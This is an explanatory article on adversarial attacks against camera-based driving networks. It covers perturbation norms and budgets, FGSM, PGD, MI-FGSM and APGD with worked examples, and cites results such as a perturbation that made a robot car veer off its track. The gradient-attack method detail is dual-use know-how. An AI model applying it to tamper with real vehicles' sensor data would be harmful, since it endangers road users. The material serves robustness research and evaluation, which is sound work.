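# Adversarial attack norms and algorithms against camera-based driving models: L-infinity, L1 and L2; FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM

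## Camera-based driving models and how attacks on them are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to a neural network's input that makes the network produce a wrong output. For a network that drives by camera, the input is an image, stored as an array of numbers that record how much red, green and blue light reached each pixel. The perturbation is an array of the same shape, which the attacker adds to the image. The attacker usually computes it from the network's gradient, which lists how fast some measure of error would change if each pixel value rose slightly.

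In *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark for driving models, researchers in Beijing tested an attack on JetBot, a small robot vehicle. It drove around a hand-built track of about six square metres with junctions and traffic lights, using a network that takes in a camera image and outputs the coordinates the car should head for. The researchers assumed that the attacker had broken into the car's software and could alter the image data passing from the camera to the network. They left the track unchanged and added a perturbation to this data, computed to push the coordinates to one side. At a right-hand turn, the car veered off towards the wooded area beside the road.

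### From camera images to a planned path

JetBot's network is a simple end-to-end driving model, a network trained as a whole to turn camera images into a planned path or control commands. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), the modern reference point for the simple kind is PilotNet, a 2016 network that learned from human drivers to map the front camera's image to a steering angle. A steering regressor like this outputs only the angle, with no map or list of objects that an engineer could inspect. Most current research models do produce such intermediate outputs. Guan and colleagues argue that these models still count as end-to-end because training shapes the intermediate parts around the final plan.

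UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced, is the most elaborate of the models discussed here. It takes in images from six cameras around the car. A feature extractor condenses each image, and an encoder transfers the result onto a bird's-eye-view grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, with the car at the centre. Five modules then work from that grid:

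- **Tracking** finds other road users, draws a three-dimensional box around each and keeps the same identity attached to it from frame to frame.
- **Mapping** marks lanes, dividers, pedestrian crossings and the drivable area.
- **Motion forecasting** combines the two and outputs six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds.
- **Occupancy prediction** estimates which cells of the grid will have something in them over the next two seconds.
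- **Planning** takes a vector that stands for the car itself, adds a command (turn left, turn right or keep forward), consults the grid and outputs six waypoints covering three seconds. When the model is running, a further optimisation step moves the waypoints away from cells that the occupancy module expects to be full.

UniAD's tracking module doesn't use the non-differentiable post-processing common in older detectors, so gradients can flow from the later modules back to the pixels, where an attacker can use them. Each module has its own loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, and UniAD's main training stage minimises the sum of all five. An attacker can choose to raise the tracking loss, the planning loss or the whole sum.

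Damage to one module does not necessarily damage the plan. In the supplement to their paper, Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the tracker at first misses a fast vehicle approaching a junction and misses a stationary car altogether, yet the planner's attention map responds strongly to both. The planner receives the bird's-eye-view grid directly, along with the earlier modules' outputs, so information that the tracker lost can still reach it.

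VAD does much the same job but represents lanes, road users and paths as vectors, which are short structured records, instead of as cells in a dense grid map. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that dense grids take a lot of computation and lose the structure of individual objects. ST-P3, an earlier camera-only model from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), has a simpler pipeline with one task each for perception, prediction and planning. It also works on much smaller images, because it crops and shrinks each one from 900 by 1,600 pixels to 224 by 480, according to the paper's appendix. Any measure that adds up changes over all pixels will therefore depend on whether the attacker alters the original or the resized image.

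### Norms and budgets

A norm measures the size of a perturbation by reducing the whole array to a single number. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives the general formula as the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 or L2 norm. As p grows without limit, the result approaches the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute entry.

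Take an image with only four pixel values, and a perturbation that changes them by 3, −4, 0 and 12.

| Norm | Rule | Value for (3, −4, 0, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest single change, ignoring sign | 12 |
| L2 | square root of the summed squared changes | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = √169 = 13 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19 |

Now suppose the attacker also changes the third value by 12. L-infinity stays at 12, while L2 rises to about 17.7 and L1 to 31. L-infinity does not depend on how many values change, whereas L1 counts all change equally, however it is spread across the values. L2 is between the two because it includes every change but squares it, so one large change raises L2 more than several small ones with the same sum.

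The budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest norm that the perturbation may have. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel value independently by up to ε. Under an L1 budget, the absolute changes to all the pixel values must sum to at most ε. A budget of 12 allows the perturbation in the table under L-infinity, but not under L2 or L1. The L1 norm of an array is never smaller than its L2 norm, and the L2 norm is never smaller than the L-infinity norm. At equal ε, an L2 budget therefore allows every perturbation that an L1 budget allows, and an L-infinity budget allows every perturbation that an L2 budget allows. The difference between the budgets becomes very large on a real camera image, which has millions of values.

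A budget also means nothing without its pixel scale. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many programs divide by 255 first, so that values run from 0 to 1. Networks often receive normalised values instead: the software subtracts the average for each colour channel and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that channel's values spread. Consider an L-infinity budget of 0.2:

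- On the 0-to-1 scale it allows a change of 51 brightness levels out of 255, which anyone would notice.
- On the 0-to-255 scale it allows a fifth of one level, and rounding the image back to whole numbers would erase the perturbation.
- On normalised values with a standard deviation of 58 levels, a typical figure for photographs, it allows between 11 and 12 levels. Some pipelines subtract the average without dividing by anything, and there 0.2 is again a fifth of a level.

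*RobustE2E* sets a uniform limit of 0.2 in its main tests but gives no pixel scale. For the JetBot car, it gives a limit of 0.01 "relative to 255", which most naturally means about two and a half pixel levels. Unless readers establish the scale first, a comparison of either number with another paper's budget can be wrong by a factor of up to 255.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model and can compute its gradients. Robustness tests usually use this setting because it approximates the worst case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, extend the term to an attacker who can also inject noise between the model's modules, for instance into the data passed from tracking to motion forecasting. Because this noise isn't added to a camera image, a limit on its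 size can't be expressed in brightness levels.

A black-box attacker cannot see the target model's gradients, but can use a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on an available model and then applying it to the target. The difficulty of this test depends on how much the two models share. Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacker knows the target's architecture, which is much more than an outsider would know about a commercial car, and computes the noise on a model of the same design.

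An attacker's level of access to the target model is separate from the choice of algorithm, although papers sometimes conflate the two. FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, the algorithms that driving studies use most, all need gradients from some model. Yan and Yin classify MI-FGSM as a white-box method, while Zhang and colleagues classify it as a black-box method because attackers often compute it on a substitute model. Both classifications are correct, since MI-FGSM can be used either way.

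An attack can also be targeted or untargeted. An untargeted attack pushes the output away from the correct answer in whatever direction works. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, as the Beijing researchers did when they chose which way the JetBot should swerve.

### Open loop, closed loop and the scores

In an open-loop test, the model produces a plan from recorded sensor data, and researchers compare the plan, which is never carried out, with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, a simulated or real vehicle follows the plan, and its movement determines what the next camera image shows. Open-loop tests are repeatable and take little computation, but Guan and colleagues note that they cannot measure whether a model recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can measure recovery, but it takes more computation, its results vary randomly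 between runs, and its images differ from those of real cameras.

Three resources recur in this literature. nuScenes is a dataset of about 15 hours of real driving in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and other sensors, and most open-loop tests use it. CARLA is a driving simulator in which a model must complete set routes in closed loop. NAVSIM falls between the two because it simulates a model's plans on real recordings, in which other road users don't react to the car. Guan and colleagues advise against comparing scores across such different protocols, and this applies equally to attacked and unattacked models.

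Planning error is the average distance in metres between the planned and the recorded path. On nuScenes, researchers commonly report it at one, two and three seconds ahead and average the three. Hu and colleagues report that UniAD's errors without any attack are 0.48, 0.96 and 1.65 metres, for an average of 1.03. Papers call this quantity "L2 error" because the distance between two points on the road is also a square root of summed squares. It is separate from the L2 norm of a perturbation, which measures pixel change at the model's input. A paper can therefore report how much an L-infinity attack raises the L2 error.

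A sensible driver might have taken many paths other than the recorded one, so a large planning error does not always mean a dangerous plan. Researchers therefore also report the collision rate, the percentage of planned paths on which the car would hit another road user. In open loop these collisions are hypothetical, since the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks regardless of what the model plans. The two scores can move in opposite directions. When Hu and colleagues added the step that moves waypoints away from occupied cells, the planning error at one second rose from 0.44 to 0.54 metres, while the collision rate fell from 0.30 to 0.13 per cent.

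Other scores, such as mean average precision (mAP) for object detectors, measure perception. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Accepting less confident detections raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object, such as cars or pedestrians, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

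Average multi-object tracking accuracy (AMOTA) scores a tracker similarly. At each of several recall levels r, it adds up false alarms, missed objects and identity switches (cases where the tracker confuses one object with another), subtracts the misses that are unavoidable at that recall, and divides by r times the number of real objects. It subtracts the result from 1, sets negative scores to zero, and averages the scores over the levels. With 100 real objects and a recall of 0.8, for example, 20 misses are unavoidable and are not penalized, so 8 false alarms and 4 identity switches give a score of 1 − 12/80, or 0.85. The measure is strict enough that UniAD scores only 0.359 on nuScenes without an attack.

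Researchers disagree about what makes an attack on a driving model dangerous. It may be the norm, which determines how much total change an attacker can make and how widely it can be spread. The search algorithm may also matter, since a better one might find a harmful perturbation where a crude one fails under the same budget. The objective may matter more than either, if an attack that ruins detection leaves the plan intact and one aimed at the planning loss does not. It is also unclear whether pixel budgets describe the right threat, since most people who might want to mislead a car can alter the road but not the data the camera sends. A single experiment rarely settles the question, because it fixes a norm, a budget, an algorithm, an objective and a level of access all at the same time.

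## How FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM search for a perturbation

Let x be the original camera image, δ the perturbation and J the loss. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes J(x + δ) while keeping the norm of δ at or below ε. Deep networks are too irregular for an exact solution, so practical attacks approximate it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, calls attacks with this kind of norm limit fixed-budget attacks. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

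FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM are fixed-budget attacks. Researchers developed them on image classifiers, usually with cross-entropy as J, a loss that grows as the network's probability for the correct class falls. The procedures need only a gradient, so an attacker can replace cross-entropy with a detection or planning loss and change nothing else. In a targeted attack, J measures the distance from the chosen wrong output, and the attacker subtracts each step instead of adding it.

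### FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

The gradient g of the loss at x has one entry for every pixel value. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change to its pixel value:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An L-infinity budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as large as the budget allows. Under this approximation, the best perturbation is therefore

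δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method. It ignores how large each gradient entry is. A pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one, because an L-infinity budget charges nothing for the extra movement.

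The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so it grows with the number of pixel values even though each value still changes by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same calculation for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, where the output shifts by εmn. Random noise with the same peak change has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

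FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose output depends only on a weighted sum of its inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on clean images and 99 per cent under FGSM with an ε of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work, and showed that it fools many of them.

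The linear approximation holds less well than this success suggests. Many networks are piecewise linear, with a different gradient on each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more of these pieces than a line in a random direction. The gradient at the original image can therefore become inaccurate well before the step ends. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) raised the budget ε from 1 to 40 brightness levels and found that FGSM's success rate against the model that supplied the gradient fell at large budgets. An ideal attacker would never do worse with a larger budget, so the drop came from the way FGSM searches.

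### PGD: short steps and a return to the budget

PGD recomputes the gradient after every short step. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
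3. Move every pixel value by a step size α along the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest image that the budget allows.
5. Repeat from the second line for a set number of steps.

Under an L-infinity budget, projection means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value. If a pixel value was originally 100 and ε is 8 levels, it may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. A step of 2 from 107 gives 109, which clipping reduces to 108. A value that began at 253 can rise only to 255, the maximum pixel value.

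Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), an older related method, starts from the original image and sets α to ε divided by the number of steps, so it stays within the budget without clipping. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that PGD does need clipping, because it starts at a random point and its step size can be chosen freely. Yan and Yin instead say that PGD differs from I-FGSM in keeping pixel values within the valid range, and Mądry and colleagues treat multi-step FGSM as essentially PGD. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "PGD" alone where a search began or how far it could move.

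Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds perturbations with close to the highest possible loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off. The runs ended far apart from one another, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out a rare perturbation with much higher loss that all the runs missed.

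PGD's extra steps made it clearly more damaging than FGSM against a driving detector. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (Al Islam and El-Wakeel, 2026) tested both attacks on a YOLOv8 object detector trained on images from a small robot car. Without an attack, the detector's precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.68. At an L-infinity budget of 0.04, FGSM reduced these to 0.38 and 0.46, and ten-step PGD reduced them to about 0.22 and 0.15. Both attacks raised the detector's training loss, so the result applies to object detection, not path planning.

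### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Five steps of ε/5 usually produce a different perturbation from one step of ε. If the search starts from the original image and no gradient entry is exactly zero, each pixel value moves up or down by ε/5 five times. It changes by the full ε only if all five moves go the same way. One move in the opposite direction leaves the change at 3ε/5, and two leave it at ε/5. FGSM changes each of these values by the full ε, so the five-step attack often makes a smaller total change under the same budget, and any advantage it has over FGSM must come from better directions.

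A random start further reduces how far such short steps can reach. If a value starts at −ε and the gradient always points upwards, five steps of ε/5 only return it to its original brightness, and it would need ten to cross the whole budget. Averaged over all random starts, a value with a constant upward gradient ends at 0.75ε, and it reaches the edge from only half of them. Mądry and colleagues allowed more total movement by using steps of 2 levels with an ε of 8, which add up to 14 levels over seven steps and 40 over twenty. On a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 50.0 per cent after seven steps and 45.8 per cent after twenty.

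Large steps can also overshoot a maximum. A sign step is the same length whether the loss is steep or almost flat, so it does not shorten as the search nears a maximum. If the best value for a pixel is half a level away and α is 2 levels, the search jumps past it and then back again. Tao and colleagues note that sign steps can fail to converge even on some simple convex problems, where every local optimum is also global, and that convergence guarantees need strong assumptions such as a smooth loss. They also object to tying α to the number of steps, as I-FGSM and MI-FGSM do, because an attacker who then wants to try a longer run must start again.

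The step size also has to fit the budget. Al Islam and El-Wakeel kept α at 0.01 for budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. One step from the original value reaches the limit of the smallest budget, but reaching the limit of the largest takes four. Ten steps cover two and a half times the largest budget. The three PGD results therefore come from rather different searches. The paper equates these budgets with 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255, although 0.04 × 255 is about 10.

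A restart repeats the entire search from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any of the runs does. Researchers usually count the cost in passes through the network. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. FGSM needs one pair of passes, and PGD needs one pair per step, multiplied by the number of runs. Mądry and colleagues' results for an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, at an ε of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, show how slowly the returns grow:

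| Attack | Pairs of passes per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

For a model like UniAD, each pair of passes covers six camera images and every module between them and the attacked loss, so a 2,000-pair search on every frame would take a lot of computation. Using fewer steps is an understandable way to reduce this, but a model that withstands a short search may still fail under a longer one.

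Cinà and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at an equal number of passes, since one attack can use several times as many passes per iteration as another. They also found that implementations of the same attack in different libraries can give significantly different results. Many implementations return the last image the search reached, which may not be the most damaging one it found.

### How the step and the projection change with the norm

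FGSM and PGD are procedures, while a norm is a constraint, so a label such as "PGD-L2" names two separate choices. The procedure remains the same when the norm changes, but the best step and the projection do not. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, derive the step for each norm from the same linear approximation that produced FGSM. Suppose the gradient is (3, −4, 0, 12) and the step may have a norm of 1:

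| Norm | Best step | Predicted rise in the loss | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (1, −1, 0, 1) | 3 + 4 + 12 = 19 | clip each change to between −ε and ε |
| L2 | (0.23, −0.31, 0, 0.92) | 13 | if the norm exceeds ε, scale all changes down by one factor |
| L1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 12 | if the norm exceeds ε, reduce all changes by one amount, stopping at zero |

The predicted rises do not rank the norms, because equal values of ε allow very different amounts of change.

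The L2 step is the gradient divided by its L2 norm. This preserves the proportions between the gradient's entries, so the most influential pixel values move furthest. Projection also preserves the perturbation's proportions. With an ε of 5, a perturbation of (6, 8) has an L2 norm of 10 and shrinks to (3, 4). The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single L2 step of length ε. It is the L2 counterpart of FGSM and doesn't use the sign function.

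The L1 norm counts all change equally, so under the linear approximation, the most effective perturbation changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient entry. Projection also tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer pixel values. For example, (5, −3, 1) has an L1 norm of 9. If ε is 6, projection reduces each absolute value by 1 to give (4, −2, 0), which has a norm of 6 and leaves the third pixel value unchanged. Finding the amount to subtract mainly requires sorting the entries, so projection is still practical for large images.

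Changing one value per step would be impractically slow on a camera image with millions of values. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) introduced SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), an attack that updates many of the values with the largest gradients at once. It takes the signs of those gradients and divides by their number, so every step has the same L1 length. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, SLIDE far outperformed PGD that changed one value per step, provided that the researchers chose a suitable share of values to update.

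The attacker still has to choose what share of the values to change at each step. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) runs SLIDE for 100 steps, keeps only gradient entries above the 99th percentile, and sets the step size to 0.255 times the budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each step changes about 31 of them. With an L1 budget of 12 on the 0-to-1 scale, a common choice for that dataset, each step changes each of these values by about 0.1, or 25 brightness levels. The same rule would change about 43,000 values per step on a full-size nuScenes image.

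Croce and Hein give a reason other than speed for spreading the step across multiple pixel values. Each value must stay between 0 and 1, so changing only one cannot use up a large L1 budget. They calculate that for an image with random pixel values, the best step usually changes more than 2ε values, or over 24 when the budget ε is 12. They also found that earlier L1 versions of PGD handled these pixel limits only approximately, which weakened the attacks.

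The norm affects only the step and the projection, so one search can switch between norms. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) does this with multi steepest descent, a method for training more resistant networks. At every step, it tries the L-infinity, L2 and L1 updates and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

Published labels often don't separate the algorithm from the norm. Yan and Yin's table of classic attacks lists FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM under L-infinity only, although PGD and MI-FGSM also have L2 versions. Their MI-FGSM formula divides the accumulated gradient by its L2 norm, which is the step Dong and colleagues give for the L2 version.

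### MI-FGSM: a running total of past gradients

PGD uses only the gradient at the current image. MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, also keeps a running total m of earlier gradients, known as momentum. It starts from the original image with m at zero and repeats two updates:

m ← μ · m + g / (sum of the absolute entries of g)

x ← x + α · sign(m)

The decay factor μ controls how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. If μ is 0, the method becomes I-FGSM, and if μ is 1, it adds up all the normalised gradients with equal weight. In their main tests, Dong and colleagues set μ to 1 and ran ten steps, with α equal to ε divided by the number of steps.

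The first update divides each gradient by its L1 norm because gradients vary widely in size from step to step, and one very steep gradient could otherwise dominate the total. This is still an L-infinity attack, with no L1 budget, because the second update uses the sign function. Dong and colleagues say that any other norm would also work for the division.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the gradient is (3, 1) at the start and (−1, 1) after one step. I-FGSM, or PGD started from the original image, first raises both values by α. It then lowers the first value by α and raises the second by α again, so the total change is (0, 2α).

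MI-FGSM first divides (3, 1) by 4, which gives (0.75, 0.25), and moves both values up as well. Both searches have now reached the same image and so receive the same second gradient. MI-FGSM divides (−1, 1) by 2 to get (−0.5, 0.5) and adds it to the total:

(0.75, 0.25) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.25, 0.75)

Both entries are still positive, so both values rise again and the total change is (2α, 2α). If the third gradient were also (−1, 1), the accumulated gradient would become (−0.25, 1.25) and the first value would fall. With a decay of 0.5 instead of 1, the first value would have fallen at the second step, since 0.375 − 0.5 is negative.

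Based on the second gradient, the sign step (−α, α) should raise the loss by 2α, while the MI-FGSM step (α, α) should leave it unchanged. MI-FGSM gives up this immediate gain on the assumption that a direction supported by several gradients is more reliable than the latest one. Momentum can carry the search past a small local peak where I-FGSM would stop, but it can also carry it past a peak that would have made a good attack.

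Dong and colleagues designed momentum mainly for transfer attacks. They argued that different networks learn similar boundaries between classes, but that each network also has its own small irregularities. I-FGSM follows one network's gradient closely at each step and can end in one of these irregularities, where the perturbation works on that network and few others. They compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks specific to its training data. FGSM has the opposite problem because it doesn't follow any one network closely enough. Momentum averages over several gradients, which should filter out the irregularities and keep the direction the networks share.

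Measured by the angle between them, MI-FGSM's successive changes to the image pointed in more similar directions than I-FGSM's. This is consistent with the paper's account, but the paper also mentions a simpler one. Steadier directions produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, and the extra size may itself help. In the five-step example, each reversed step leaves a pixel value 2ε/5 further from the edge of its allowed range. Two attacks with the same L-infinity budget can therefore differ in total change because one reverses less often.

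The transfer argument is not a strong reason to expect momentum to help when the attacker already has the target's gradients. In Dong and colleagues' white-box tests on four ImageNet classifiers, at an ε of 16 levels, FGSM succeeded on 55 to 73 per cent of images, I-FGSM on 98.6 to 100 per cent and MI-FGSM on 98.5 to 100 per cent. Because I-FGSM already succeeded on almost every image, these tests could hardly have shown a benefit from momentum, but momentum did not noticeably weaken the attack.

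### APGD and AutoAttack

PGD's results depend on settings that researchers choose by hand, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), which leaves the user to choose only the number of steps. APGD starts with a very large step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, starting with steps 22, 41, 57 and 70 in a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

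APGD also uses a form of momentum, but applies it to the image rather than the gradient. Each move combines 75 per cent of the new step with 25 per cent of the previous move.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The average difference was small, with accuracy under attack at 54.00 per cent for APGD and 54.84 per cent for the hand-set version that most often did best. A researcher can therefore come close to APGD by trying several step sizes, but this requires running several searches.

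The choice of loss can also cause a search to fail. When a classifier is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero. On one published classifier this happened for nearly every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the classifier's output scores by a constant. They therefore designed the difference of logits ratio, a loss that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number.

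AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, one for each loss. The third, FAB, is also a white-box attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, tests up to 5,000 altered images without using gradients. The version of APGD with the new loss makes a separate 100-step run towards each of nine wrong classes, so the two APGD versions alone can take 1,000 pairs of passes per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10 per cent lower than in the original papers.

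*Mind the Box* extends APGD to L1 budgets, where the attack must also choose how many pixel values to change in each step. The L1 version starts by changing a fifth of all values, then adjusts that share according to how many values the best perturbation so far has altered. A variant spends the first 60 per cent of its steps under budgets of 3ε and then 2ε before tightening to ε, because good perturbations are easier to find under a larger budget.

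The published AutoAttack applies only to classifiers because its second loss compares class scores, which a planner that outputs waypoints doesn't produce. But APGD's step-size rules need only a loss and its gradient, so an attacker could use them with a planning loss.

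## What L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets allow on a camera image

Unlike an L-infinity budget, L1 and L2 budgets limit only an aggregate of the changes, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixel values. This lets L1 and L2 attacks change individual pixels far more than an L-infinity attack does, but only if their budgets are large enough.

The peak change of a perturbation, its L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any one pixel value. The total change, its L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute changes over the whole image. Every perturbation has both, whichever norm limited the attacker.

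### Four pixel values under five budgets

Suppose an image has four pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale, and the gradient of the loss is (4, 2, −1, 1). The linear approximation behind FGSM gives the best perturbation for each budget:

| Budget | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in the loss | Peak change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
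| L2, 0.1 | (0.085, 0.043, −0.021, 0.021) | 0.469 | 0.085 | 0.171 |
| L1, 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L2, 0.2 | (0.171, 0.085, −0.043, 0.043) | 0.938 | 0.171 | 0.341 |
| L1, 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With an ε of 0.1 in every norm, the L-infinity attack does the most damage and the L1 attack the least. None of the attacks can change any value by more than 0.1, and only the L-infinity attack can change all four values by that much at once.

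The last two rows use larger budgets. Changing all four values by 0.1 produces an L2 norm of 0.2 and an L1 norm of 0.4, so these are arguably the fair equivalents of an L-infinity budget of 0.1. With these budgets the ranking reverses, and the L1 attack raises the loss twice as much as the L-infinity attack, with the same total change and four times the peak change. The image and the gradient are the same as before, so the reversal comes entirely from how the budgets are matched.

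### Dual norms and matched budgets

The predicted rises in the table follow from one formula. If the perturbation has an Lp budget of ε, the largest rise that the linear approximation allows is

ε · ‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖g‖q is the Lq norm of the gradient, and Lq is the dual of the Lp norm. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. The gradient (4, 2, −1, 1) has an L1 norm of 8, an L2 norm of √22, or about 4.69, and an L-infinity norm of 4. Multiplying these by 0.1 gives the first three rises in the table.

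For an image with n pixel values, the L2 budget that matches a given L-infinity budget is √n times as large, and the matching L1 budget is n times as large. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) uses this scaling on the assumption that the threshold at which people notice a perturbation grows in the same way. With budgets scaled this way, the paper finds that vulnerability grows in proportion to n times the typical size of a gradient entry, whichever norm the attacker uses.

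That result assumes the gradient entries are roughly equal in size. If the gradient in the example were (2, 2, −2, 2), all three matched budgets would give a rise of exactly 0.8. When the entries differ in size, the L1 attack's rise exceeds the L-infinity attack's by a factor equal to the largest entry size divided by the average size, which is 4/2 = 2 in the example. For the L2 attack, the factor is the root-mean-square entry divided by the average size, or about 1.17.

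The paper also predicts that images with more pixels are easier to attack. Developers usually give a new network random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, n, so a typical weight shrinks as 1/√n. An L-infinity attack can change all n inputs so that their small effects add up, and the total effect grows as √n. A full-size nuScenes image has about 1,400 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this rule the same change per value would be 37.5 times as effective.

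Trained detectors don't follow the rule exactly. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) retrained a camera-based detector called BEVDet on images with four times as many pixels, which should have doubled an attack's effect on the loss. They measured performance with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with other measures of accuracy. Under ten-step PGD limited to 0.2 brightness levels out of 255, the score fell from 41.0 to 20.1 with the larger images and from 37.2 to 19.9 with the smaller ones. At a limit of one level, the version with larger images still scored higher, 10.8 against 6.8.

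Some relations between the budgets hold for any loss, with no linear approximation. For every perturbation δ of n values:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁

‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞

The first line is why an L-infinity budget allows the most at equal ε. The second line implies that the order reverses for matched budgets. The L1 budget then allows every perturbation that the L2 budget allows, and the L2 budget allows every perturbation that the L-infinity budget allows. A perfect search under a matched L1 budget could therefore never do worse than one under the L-infinity budget. If an L1 attack does less damage in such a test, its search must have missed a more damaging perturbation within its budget.

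Researchers who attack image classifiers don't usually match budgets by dimension. Croce and Hein give 8/255, 0.5 and 12 as the usual L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L1 norm of about 96, so the usual L2 and L1 budgets are about 29 and 12 per cent of the matched ones.

### How the pixel range limits concentration

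A pixel value can't go below black or above white, which limits how far an L1 attacker can concentrate a perturbation. If the first value in the example is 0.8 and the others are mid-grey, the first can rise by only 0.2. Under Croce and Hein's rule for the best step, the attacker then applies the remaining 0.2 of the budget to the value with the next-largest gradient entry. The perturbation becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0), and the predicted rise falls from 1.6 to 1.2. That is still more than the L2 attack achieves, and the largest change to any one value is half what it was before.

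The pixel range also affects the projection. For example, a search with an L1 budget of 0.5 might try to raise image values of 0.9 and 0.5 by 0.8 and 0.4. Projecting onto the L1 budget alone subtracts 0.35 from each change and leaves 0.45 and 0.05. Clipping to the pixel range then cuts the first change to 0.1, so the total change is 0.15, less than a third of the budget. Croce and Hein's exact projection applies both limits together and returns changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the whole budget.

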